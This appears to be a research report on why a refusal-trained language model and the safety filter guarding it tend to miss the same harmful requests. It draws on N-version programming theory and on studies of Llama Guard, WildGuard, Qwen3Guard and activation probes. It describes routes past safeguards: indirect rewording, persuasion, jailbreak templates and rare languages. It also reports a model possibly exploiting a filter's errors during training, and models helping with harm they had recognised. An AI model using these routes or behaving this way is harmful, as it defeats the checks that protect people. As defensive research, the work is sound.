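The first criticism was that Knight and Leveson hadn't done N-version programming properly, because the programmers were students on a course, the program was small, the testing was thin, and there was no rigorous development process. Knight and Leveson answer that their programs' average failure rate of 0.07% was much lower than the rates UCLA had published for its own experiments, which also used students. They also say that they isolated their programmers in the same way as UCLA, and that some of theirs were 3,000 miles apart. The UCLA program was longer, but both were small by industry standards. The UCLA specification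 was 64 pages long partly because it prescribed algorithms, which Knight and Leveson think left the programmers less room to differ.

The second complaint was that UCLA had obtained different results. Its team removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting the programs, and found only one pair of identical faults. Knight and Leveson reply that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. They also found no evidence that UCLA had tested whether the failures were independent. A NASA-led group that included Kelly did test this, on twenty programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs, and also rejected independence. This seems to me the most convincing part of the reply, because the group's development method was close to the one the critics preferred.

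The reply doesn't show how large the overlap would be for professional programmers or much bigger systems. Knight and Leveson say that their result is conditional on the application they tested and may not extend to others. They rejected the assumption of independence for this program, but didn't conclude that N-version programming never works.

### From two programs to a model and a filter

A model trained to refuse, with a safety filter around it, resembles a nuclear plant's protection system, one of the standard systems in this literature. Two channels monitor the reactor and either can shut it down, so the system fails only if both channels fail. Littlewood and colleagues derive their main formulas for this arrangement, without majority voting. Those formulas therefore apply directly to a stack in which either layer can block a request.

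The assumption that difficulty varies also holds for harmful requests, some of which are blunt and others ambiguous, obscure or heavily disguised. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that some harmful behaviours are easier to elicit than others, and that this correlates any two detectors, however they work. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, extends the argument from human programmers to redundant systems generally, whose components may be more likely to fail in some operating environments than in others. It is hard to measure how much of the overlap in AI stacks comes from difficulty.

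A model learns to respond to requests and a filter learns to classify text, so Littlewood and Miller's version, with two difficulty functions, fits better than the assumption of a single population. A long role-play might weaken the model's refusals while leaving the dangerous question clearly visible to the filter. A question about lethal doses that could come from a nurse or a poisoner would probably be hard for both. Littlewood and colleagues say that any claim of low correlation needs positive evidence, even for engineering systems whose channels use different sensors and principles.

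Of the assumptions behind the estimate, isolated development is the one most likely to fail in a way that makes the joint miss rate higher than estimated. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, note that most of these models make very restrictive assumptions and suit versions developed "in rigorous isolation". A model trained to refuse and its filter may share training data or descend from the same base model. The filter may then have inherited the model's particular weaknesses, so their misses can be correlated even on requests of equal difficulty. The joint miss rate of 2.5% in the worked example assumes that the filter inherited none of them. If the filter missed exactly the requests that the model answered, the rate would be 6.8%.

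Eckhardt and Lee's result describes the average over all the pairs that developers might have built, and they acknowledge that two particular versions may fail on entirely different inputs. A company has one model and one filter, so it can't estimate $\theta(x)$ without building many more. The theory gives the company good reason to expect similar layers' failures to be positively correlated, but the company has to measure the joint miss rate of its own pair.

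Finally, Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution. This is reasonable for radar reflections, but not for someone who is trying to get past the layers. Suppose an attacker learns to recognise the hard requests in the example and sends only those. Each layer misses half of them, and because difficulty no longer varies, the two layers fail independently. Multiplying their miss rates now gives the correct joint miss rate, 25%, which is ten times what it was for the original mix of requests.

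## One rule, the same data, related models

Knight and Leveson kept their programmers apart, and the programs still failed together. A filter and the model it guards often share parts of their development as well. A company may write one policy for both, use the same people or AI system to label examples for both, take those examples from the same collections, and build both on the same base model (a model already trained on large amounts of text, which a developer then adapts). Each of these can lead both layers to make the same mistake, in addition to the failures they share because some requests are hard.

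Several developers have published how they built their filters. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's, *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the Allen Institute for AI's, and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes Alibaba's. All three are text filters that anyone can download. Cunningham and colleagues describe filters that Anthropic puts around its own Claude models.

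| Filter | Base model | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama 2 7B (Meta) | Meta's own staff |
| WildGuard | Mistral 7B (Mistral AI) | Mostly GPT-4, with a human audit |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Human annotators, and a vote among Qwen models |
| Anthropic's exchange filter | Claude Haiku 3.5 (Anthropic) | Synthetic examples based on a constitution |

The three open guards aren't tied to any particular model, so what they share with the protected model depends on which model a developer uses them with.

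### An error in the rule

A filter's policy lists the kinds of content it forbids and describes where each begins. Llama Guard's policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning. Qwen3Guard's has nine, including categories for personal information and copyright that Llama Guard's lacks.

Llama Guard receives the policy along with the conversation, and Inan and colleagues wanted it to enforce only the categories in that policy. So for some harmful training examples, they removed from the policy every category the example violated and changed the example's label from unsafe to safe.

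In one of their illustrations, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant replies, "Go to the zoo, steal one." This answer is unsafe under the full policy because it falls under criminal planning. If we delete that category, the correct label becomes "safe", although the advice is just as harmful. A filter that then lets the answer through follows the rule but fails to serve its purpose, which is to stop harmful answers.

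This is useful for a customer who wants to enforce a different policy. It is a problem if a developer accidentally omits a category and uses the same list for both layers. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful requests that the policy covers and 50 that it omits. If each layer independently misses 10% of the 1,000, ten get past both. All of the other 50 get through because both layers follow the policy.

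If a developer labels this test by the policy, the 50 count as harmless, the joint miss rate is 1%, and phi is zero. If the developer labels it by the policy's purpose, 1,050 requests count as harmful and 60 of them get past both layers, so the joint miss rate is 5.7% and phi is 0.30. Labelling by the policy can even lower a layer's score for catching harmful requests that its rule misses. If the filter blocked some of the 50, the developer would record false alarms and might retrain the filter to allow those requests.

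N-version programming has the same limitation. Separate teams can't protect a system from an error in their common specification, because each team implements what the specification requires. Knight and Leveson had tried to remove such errors, so the shared failures they counted are in addition to any that a bad specification would have caused. If the 28th program, which they used to judge the others, had contained the same specification error, Knight and Leveson would not have recorded the resulting failures.

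A rule can also cover a harm but set the threshold in the wrong place. The Qwen Team gave Qwen3Guard a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies. Strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. The team scored both modes with F1, which combines the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On prompts from Aegis, a public test set, the largest version scored 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation test set, loose mode scored higher, with 81.3 against 68.8 for strict mode. The two test sets use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe, and a score on either can't show which threshold is right.

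The red-teaming of Anthropic's filters, in which people attacked the system to find its weaknesses, had a similar limit. Cunningham and colleagues trained the filters with a constitution about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the red-teamers tried to get answers to questions about such weapons too. This is a sensible test for filters with that job, but it can't reveal a harm that the constitution leaves out.

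A safety filter and a model trained to refuse can share a rule even if they share nothing else. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a model that reasons over a written policy, and Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, ran it with the policy from Meta's Llama Guard. If a developer had also used that policy's list of harms to train a model to refuse, any omission in the list would affect both the filter and the model.

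### Who labels the examples

No policy settles every case, so someone has to decide how it applies to each training example. A layer trained on those decisions learns the labeller's reading of the policy, including any mistakes.

Meta's in-house red team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses for Llama Guard. Inan and colleagues say they kept this data and process separate from the red-teaming of Meta's production models. This separation rules out some overlap, but the same people could still apply the same idea of harm in both jobs.

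GPT-4 checked most of WildGuard's synthetic examples. Rao and colleagues compared 500 of GPT-4's labels with the majority view of human annotators, who agreed with GPT-4 about harmfulness on 92% of prompts and 82% of responses. Some of the disagreements over responses may not be GPT-4's mistakes, because the annotators for WildGuard's test set agreed only moderately with each other about which responses were harmful. But if another developer uses GPT-4 to label examples for refusal training, some of the same mistakes are likely to reach both WildGuard and that developer's model.

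Qwen3Guard is more closely tied to the models it is likely to guard. Its training set has over 1.19 million examples, and the Qwen Team had several Qwen models vote on the ones that people hadn't labelled. The votes had an F1 above 90 against human labels on a validation set. Another Qwen model then helped correct the remaining labels. Voting removes mistakes that only one model makes, but it keeps the mistakes that most of them make, and a Qwen model behind the filter may well make those too.

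A shared labeller can also make a test miss joint failures. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of an open language model, uses WildGuard to decide whether the model has refused a harmful request. This is a reasonable way to test a model by itself. But if a developer uses WildGuard's harm labels both to filter answers and to count the harmful answers that get through, the count will always be zero, because the filter passes only answers that WildGuard has labelled harmless.

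### Where the examples come from

Anthropic has published conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from its models. Inan and colleagues took the first message from each of these conversations and used an internal Llama model to write new responses. Rao and colleagues also used Anthropic's published prompts, including some from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. WildGuard was therefore trained partly on prompts that developers can also use to train the assistant itself, as Anthropic did.

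The Allen Institute's work links the two layers more directly. Rao and colleagues used a method called WildTeaming to write jailbreaks for WildGuard. It starts with real chatbot conversations. OpenAI's moderation tool picks out requests that may be harmful, and GPT-4 identifies the tricks users tried in them. The method then combines two to seven of these tricks at random with a plain request. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) applies the same method to refusal training. It introduces WildJailbreak, a dataset of such prompts, and uses it to fine-tune Tulu 2, a model with seven billion parameters.

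If a developer puts WildGuard around that model, both layers will have learned about jailbreaks from the same method. A trick that the moderation tool missed could be absent from the training of both. Good examples still reduce each layer's misses on the tricks they cover, so shared data doesn't necessarily make the stack worse overall. But the two layers are more likely to miss the same remaining tricks. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, their difficulty functions become more alike.

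A harm missing from the policy can also be missing from the training examples. To write prompts for Qwen3Guard, the Qwen Team divided the policy into detailed topics, collected a few prompts for each, and asked language models to write more like them. This procedure doesn't deliberately produce examples of harms the policy omits. For harmful answers, the team used base models such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base, because models trained to refuse rarely write them. Qwen3Guard therefore learned what a harmful answer looks like partly from related models.

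### A filter that trains the model

The filter's judgments can be used to train the model. The Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard to make a small chat model, Qwen3-4B, safer. The model responded to harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, and in the simplest version it received a reward of 1 if Qwen3Guard judged both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. With this reward, it learned to refuse almost everything. The team then added a second model to score helpfulness and penalised refusals, which cut the refusal rate from 96.6% to 5.3% when the model answered without written reasoning.

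Under either reward, a harmful answer gets no extra penalty if Qwen3Guard classifies it as safe. Training therefore tends to remove the harmful answers that the filter detects and leave those it misses. If a developer then uses Qwen3Guard to filter the retrained model, it may catch a smaller share of the remaining harmful answers than one would expect from its overall miss rate.

The team graded the retrained model with other models because it might have only learned to exploit Qwen3Guard's errors. The model improved, but the measured gain depended on the grader. WildGuard classified 98.1% of its responses as safe, up from 64.7%, while a much larger Qwen model classified 86.5% as safe, up from 47.5%. These figures don't measure how often the retrained model and Qwen3Guard fail together.

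### A common base model

A filter also inherits abilities from its base model. Qwen3Guard did well even in languages with little filter training data, which the Qwen Team attributes to the multilingual Qwen3 models it was built on. In the team's tests of harmful prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic, while WildGuard, built on Mistral 7B, scored 93.9 in English but only 17.3 in Arabic. The filters' training data also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the base models. But if filters inherit strengths from their base models, they presumably inherit weaknesses too, and a filter from the same family as the protected model would share some of that model's weaknesses.

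We know that Anthropic's filters and the models they guard both belong to its Claude family. Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 into the exchange filter that guards Claude Opus 4, and a later version uses Claude Haiku 4.5. This doesn't show that Claude's refusal training used the filters' constitution or synthetic examples. An outsider would need the training records of both layers to find out how much they share.

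### How often language models make the same mistakes

Comparisons between language models give some idea of how much a common origin matters. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

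When two models both answered a question wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but certain pairs agreed far more often than average. Two related Llama models agreed on 97% of their shared errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on almost all of theirs, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Models bought from different vendors may therefore share an origin.

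Kim and colleagues then used regression to separate the possible reasons. Having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on Helm. Having the same architecture raised it by another 7.6 points on Hugging Face. If we add up their coefficients, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more often on Hugging Face and 13.5 points more often on Helm. Better models therefore tend to make more similar mistakes, even if different companies built them.

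These figures don't translate directly into a stack's joint miss rate, which is how often the filter and the model are both wrong about a harmful request. The main measure that Kim and colleagues use starts from questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often that happens. A filter also has only two possible verdicts, so if it and the model are both wrong about a harmful request, they are wrong in the same way.

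Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that comes closer:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models choose the same option, given the probabilities that each assigns to the options. The chance level, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the same probability for two independent models that are as accurate as the real ones and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. The measure is zero if the real models agree no more than these would. For two layers that give yes-or-no verdicts and have equal miss rates on harmful requests, the measure equals phi.

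Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. On two sets of hard questions, the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues call their analysis of the trend's causes preliminary.

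Goel and colleagues also tested models as graders, which is closer to what an output filter does. Nine models judged whether written answers from 39 others were correct, without seeing the right answer. Graders gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues found a similar bias and explain that a grader accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake itself. A filter that shares the model's mistaken beliefs could approve a harmful answer in the same way.

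*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found substantial overlap. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training did not lower it. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, according to the study. But some of the correlation must come from the events themselves, because an unlikely outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

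*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares fifteen models on multiple-choice legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. But for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

For a stack in which any layer can block a request, the most relevant figure is the share of questions that all fifteen models got wrong, which was only 1.6%. Extra models can therefore still help even if their errors overlap heavily. But the errors were far from independent. Fifteen independent models would all have been wrong on about 0.003% of questions even if each had been right only half the time. A stack would also block every request that any of its fifteen layers wrongly flagged, because it has no way to tell which layer is right.

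This is only indirect evidence about a filter and the model it guards. The studies compare models doing the same task, mostly answering questions with a known answer, whereas a filter classifies text and the model it protects decides how to respond. Two models that make the same mistakes about law may still react differently to a disguised request for a weapon. Yang and Karne provide more direct evidence. Yang found that LLM judges from different vendors tend to miss the same harmful actions. Karne tested a Google model with text guards from Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and the Allen Institute, and found that the model and the guards tended to miss the same requests, especially those that don't state the harm bluntly.

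## What model and filter each take harm to look like

A model trained to refuse can answer a harmful request for two reasons. It may fail to detect the harm and process the request much as it would a harmless one, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. The user gets an answer either way, so a developer can't tell from the refusal rate which failure occurred.

A filter is more likely to help when the model recognises harm but answers anyway than when the model doesn't recognise it. Suppose both recognise roughly the same kinds of harm, perhaps because they were trained on the same examples. The filter will then probably miss whatever the model misses, but it can still block a request that the model recognised as harmful and answered, because the filter only has to recognise harm.

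In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), a study of models that anyone can download, models often identified a harm correctly and then gave guidance on causing it. This happened in 4% of cases about trafficking and 79% of cases about surveillance. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, calls this "informed compliance".

An agent can also stop recognising harm partway through a task. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. When the models reasoned in writing and saw all of a task's pages together, their answer was to stop on 90–97% of harmful tasks and 9–15% of matching harmless ones. Just before the final click, the agents' answer was to stop on 29–45% of harmful tasks if the fact that revealed the harm was on the current screen, but on only 2–14% if they had read it several screens earlier. A filter that received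 all the pages at once might therefore catch an action that the agent no longer recognises as harmful, even if both ran on the same model.

### Separate readings for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the difference inside three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. Chat software places each request in a fixed template, so the model reads a few formatting markers between the user's last word and its own answer. The researchers compared the activations at the end of the request with those at the end of the template. Removing the closing markers lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on plainly harmful requests from 96% to 59%.

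At the end of the request and again at the end of the template, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. Then they checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to. Harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to the refused harmful ones at the end of the request, but closer to the answered harmless ones at the end of the template. So the harm was reflected in the activations at the end of the request, even though the model didn't refuse.

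This is only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations. Each direction is the difference between two such averages. They took a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the template. Steering Llama 3 along either one made it refuse most harmless requests.

To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, they added a question after each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". When the request was harmless, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore affects the model's judgment of harm, while the refusal direction mostly affects whether it refuses.

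Zhao and colleagues call their result an existence proof, and their models were small. Later work supports it in others. *HARC* (2026) finds the separation in five model families, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds it in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, where the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.16. (Identical directions would score 1 and perpendicular ones 0.)

Zhao and colleagues found that two kinds of jailbreak, strings of text found by automated search and templates wrapped around a request, suppressed the refusal reading but sometimes left the harm reading high. Persuasion, which rewrites the request to argue for answering it, sometimes lowered the harm reading too. However, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites a study by Ball and colleagues in which effective jailbreaks suppressed the harm reading.

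### Latent Guard

If the harm reading stays high when refusal fails, a developer can use it as a filter. Zhao and colleagues built such a filter, called Latent Guard. It averages the protected model's activations over 100 harmful examples and over 100 harmless ones, then flags a new request if the activations it produces are closer to the harmful average. Latent Guard needs no training and almost no extra computation.

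They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's text guard, on harmful requests that each model had answered. The figures below are recall on those requests, which is the measure that matters for a stack. Each cell lists Latent Guard first and Llama Guard 3 second.

| Harmful requests the model answered | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 94% / 46% | 59% / 37% | 55% / 59% |
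| Persuasion | 42% / 0% | 65% / 7% | 75% / 18% |
| Jailbreak templates | 100% / 76% | 100% / 50% | 54% / 91% |
| Searched-for strings | 100% / 100% | 91% / 99% | 100% / 98% |

Latent Guard did better in eight of the twelve comparisons. On Llama 2, it caught almost all of the plain requests that the model had answered, so most of those misses look like failures to act on harm the model had detected. On Qwen2, it caught only 55% of such requests.

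These figures are hard to apply to a deployed filter because Zhao and colleagues didn't set the two guards to the same false-alarm rate. Latent Guard wrongly flagged 21.5% of the harmless requests that Llama 3 had refused, and Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 50%. Those requests are unusually tricky, but a filter that checks every user's requests needs a much stricter threshold for flagging than either guard may have had. Zhao and colleagues also say that Latent Guard can fail on requests unlike its examples.

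### Rare languages

An earlier example in this report supposed that neither layer handled some language well. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested what happens inside the model in such languages. They gave three models harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages that are common online, but only 43.9% in six that are rare online, such as Amharic and Khmer. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the rare languages, so their refusals weren't random.

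Aziz and colleagues then took a harmfulness direction from the common languages and used it to score requests in the others. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, so the activations still carried information about harm. But harmful requests generally scored lower in the rare languages, closer to the range where the models don't refuse. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations restored many refusals, and the rare languages needed more of it added.

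They conclude that these are mostly failures to act. But the lower scores, which reflect weaker recognition of harm, are a problem for a filter. Many of the requests that the model answers could score below a threshold chosen in English, so a probe that reads the same direction would miss them, even though it would still rank harmful requests above harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found that such thresholds often transferred poorly, and that one or two examples of each kind in the new language often improved them.

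Which of the two failures is more common also varies by model. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each rare language, and added the harmfulness direction whenever it flagged a request. Of the harmful requests that still got through on Google's Gemma 2, the classifier had failed to flag 94%. On Qwen2.5, it had flagged 68% of them, but the model didn't refuse even with the direction added.

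### One request in three wordings

In a September 2026 study, Karne tests a model and its filters on the same requests, changing only how plainly each request states its aim. The study uses 647 harmful requests from three public test sets. Each appears in its original wording and in two others written by a Claude model. Of the three wordings, the indirect one implies the aim, the direct one states it plainly, and the blunt one states it outright without softening it.

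Two language models checked whether the three versions of each request asked for the same thing. One of them had also written most of the new versions, so it could have approved its own mistakes. Two people therefore checked a sample of 100 requests. One judged that all three versions asked for the same thing in 97 cases, and the other judged that they did in all 100.

The protected model was Google's Gemma-4-31B. Karne sampled eight responses to each version of a request and counted the version as answered if at least one response gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 requests in the indirect wording, 71 in the direct wording and 12 in the blunt wording. Karne calls a request flipped if Gemma refused it every time in one wording and answered it in a softer one. Gemma refused 344 requests in the blunt wording but answered them in a softer one.

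Karne tested seven filters. Four are text guards: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Two are probes on Gemma's activations. One reads the last token (a word or part of a word) of the request, and the other learns which tokens to weight. The seventh is Karne's own version of Latent Guard. All seven read the request, not the answer, and Karne set each to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat.

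The text guards flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% in the indirect wording, 77% in the direct and 94% in the blunt. gpt-oss-safeguard changed least, from 59% to 76%. Gemma answered more requests as the wording became softer, so the text guards flagged the fewest requests in the wording that Gemma answered most often.

### Recall on answered requests

Developers usually test a filter on a set of harmful requests and count every catch equally. For example, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 and reported F1 scores of 99, 83 and 84 out of 100 on three such sets. They take this as evidence that the model's internal states already contain the information a filter needs. But the scores also count catches of requests that the model would have refused anyway, which don't make the filter and model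 together any safer.

Karne therefore measured recall separately on the requests that Gemma answered and those it refused. These are the results for the indirect wording.

| Filter | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Flipped requests let through, of 344 | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 | 0.29 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 | 0.16 |
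| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 | 0.07 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 | 0.47 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 | 0.49 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 | 0.42 |

The last column is calculated from Karne's published figures, and Karne does not report it. The flipped requests in the fourth column are those that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly, and a few of them come from the direct wording.

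In every wording, every filter caught a smaller share of answered requests than of refused ones. In the indirect wording, Llama Guard 3 caught refused requests 6.4 times as often as answered ones, while for gpt-oss-safeguard the ratio was only 1.1. Loosening the thresholds helped but didn't remove the gap. Even when Karne let the text guards flag 10% of ordinary prompts, they caught refused requests 1.7 times as often as answered ones on average and let through more than a third of the flipped requests.

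The three filters that read Gemma's activations had the highest phi. They did well on a common measure, ranking a harmful request above an ordinary prompt 83–92% of the time, and they caught more of the refused requests than any text guard. But on answered requests they did worse than every text guard except Llama Guard 3. This makes sense if they depend on the same weak signal of harm that failed to make Gemma refuse. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors*, which covers 15 models, similarly reports that filters that read harm from a model's activations did no better than treating the model's own refusal as the alarm, at the same false-alarm rate.

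### Joint failures in Karne's figures

Karne doesn't give joint miss rates in the form used earlier in this report, so the rates here are calculated from the published tables of recalls. The counts below are for Llama Guard 3 and the indirect wording.

| | Filter misses | Filter catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers | 326 | 14 | 340 |
| Model refuses | 226 | 81 | 307 |
| Total | 552 | 95 | 647 |

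This gives

$$\phi = \frac{326 \times 81 - 14 \times 226}{\sqrt{340 \times 307 \times 552 \times 95}} \approx 0.31.$$

The filter caught 14 of the 340 requests that Gemma answered. If the misses were independent, it would have caught about 50, because it flagged 15% of all the requests. Both layers missed the other 326, compared with the 290 expected under independence. The difference looks small because the filter already misses 85% of requests in this wording and can't do much worse. With these miss rates, phi can't exceed about 0.44.

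The result for gpt-oss-safeguard is quite different. It caught 188 of the requests the model answered and 192 of those it refused, so both layers missed 152, compared with the 140 expected if their misses were independent. Phi is only about 0.07. This guard reasons over a written policy, which may make it less dependent on wording.

That figure has two caveats. Between runs, 17–25% of the guard's verdicts changed, because its scores were so close to the threshold that numerical noise decided some verdicts. Karne used the majority verdict from three runs, but any remaining noise would bring phi closer to zero without making the filter any better. Phi is also higher, about 0.27, for the direct wording, where the guard caught 78% of refused requests but only 39% of answered ones.

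The second calculation shows how much the wording contributes. Suppose a developer tests Gemma and Llama Guard 3 on an equal mix of all three wordings. Gemma answers 21.8% of these requests and Llama Guard 3 misses 38%. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 8.3%.

Now suppose the misses are independent within each wording. The joint miss rate is then the average of the three products:

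$$\frac{0.526 \times 0.85 + 0.110 \times 0.23 + 0.019 \times 0.06}{3} \approx 15.8\%.$$

The observed rate of joint failure, where the model answered a request and the filter missed it, is about 19.5%. The developer who multiplied the overall rates would have underestimated this rate by more than half.

Wording is a common cause here, as the tainted food was for the two actors. It accounts for about two thirds of the gap between 8.3% and 19.5%. The rest arises because both layers tend to miss the same requests even within a single level of wording. Some of these requests may be more indirect than others at the same level, since three levels are a coarse measure. The equal mix of levels is also arbitrary, and real traffic would give different figures.

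### Stacking the filters

Karne also paired the filters, blocking a request if either one flagged it. With each filter at its own 1% threshold, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 108 of the 344 flipped requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts, and when Karne adjusted gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold to flag the same share, it let through only 116 by itself.

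When Karne held every pair to a combined 1%, none of the 21 pairs beat the best single filter. The best pair let through 163, and all seven filters together let through 184. Karne also tried averaging two filters' scores instead of letting either one block on its own. Averaging helped only one pair, again WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which then let through 133.

Karne's explanation is that the filters miss the same kind of request. Fifteen of the 21 pairs of filters missed more flipped requests together than would be expected if their misses were independent, but never many more. The largest gap was 203 shared misses against an expected 180, and several pairs matched the expected number almost exactly.

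Among the flipped requests, then, the filters' misses are close to independent. Stacking the filters failed mainly because each had a high miss rate on these requests, and because keeping the total false-alarm rate at 1% required stricter thresholds, which raised the miss rates further. The ten invented layers in the difficult language had the same problem of high individual miss rates.

### The wording inside the model and the guard

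To find out why Gemma answers the softer requests, Karne used the method of Zhao and colleagues to measure its harm reading at the end of each request. The readings are in standard deviations of the reading on ordinary prompts. For requests that Gemma refused, the average reading rose from 3.1 in the indirect wording to 4.9 in the blunt one. For requests that Gemma answered, the average stayed between 1.2 and 1.5. For the 344 flipped requests, the reading was on average 3.8 lower in the softer wording that Gemma answered than in the blunt one.

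These misses therefore look more like failures to recognise harm than failures to act on it, unlike the jailbreaks that left the harm reading high in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Latent Guard applies a threshold to the same reading. Karne's 1% threshold was 2.1, above the average for answered requests and below the average for refused ones, which is why Latent Guard misses so much of what Gemma answers.

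Qwen3Guard is a different model from a different company, and it reads only the text. Karne found that Qwen3Guard's internal harm reading also fell as the wording softened, by 2.1 on its own scale for the flipped requests. Llama Guard 3 had the same pattern. So a model and a filter can make the same mistake about what harm looks like even if the filter has no access to the model's activations.

Karne then tested whether bluntness itself changes Qwen3Guard's verdict. Karne used half of the requests to compute an explicitness direction, the average change in the guard's activations from the indirect wording to the blunt one. For the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma had answered, Karne added this direction to the guard's activations without changing the text.

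| Direction added | Flagged after half a step | Flagged after a full step |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | 91% | 100% |
| Explicitness, with the harm direction removed | 57% | 85% |
| Explicitness, from harmless prompts only | 70% | 96% |
| Random | 28% | 26% |

Without steering, the guard flagged 26% of these requests. A full step is the average distance between a request's indirect and blunt versions.

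The third row matters most because its direction contains no information about harmful content. Karne calculated it from 450 harmless prompts, each written in the same three wordings. Adding it still made the guard flag almost everything. The guard seems to treat blunt phrasing as a sign of danger, at least when the request is harmful. But this was one intervention on one guard, and removing a single harm direction may leave other information about harm in place. Karne describes the result as consistent with the rest of the study rather than as proof.

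### Is an indirect request a milder one?

For 297 of the 344 flipped requests (86%), two automatic graders agreed that at least one of Gemma's answers was harmful when judged against the original request instead of the softened one. Karne used the original request to test whether softening had made the requests mild enough that Gemma was right to answer them and the filters were right to let them through. Two people also graded a sample of 200 answers, without being told that Gemma might have received a different wording. One graded 198 answers and rated all of them harmful, and the other graded all 200 and rated 194 harmful.

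This is a good reply to the objection as stated, because the asker gets the same harmful help from the softer wording. It doesn't show that people who ask indirectly are as likely to mean harm as people who ask bluntly. A novelist may well phrase a question the way a cautious criminal would. If most indirect questions come from novelists, blocking them causes more false alarms than blocking blunt ones, and a developer could reasonably choose a different threshold for them.

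The gap in recall could also arise if Gemma answers the less serious requests and the filters catch the more serious ones. To check this, Karne divided the requests into eight categories of harm. Across the four text guards together, recall was higher on refused requests in every category, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. The flipped requests are even better evidence because each request serves as its own comparison.

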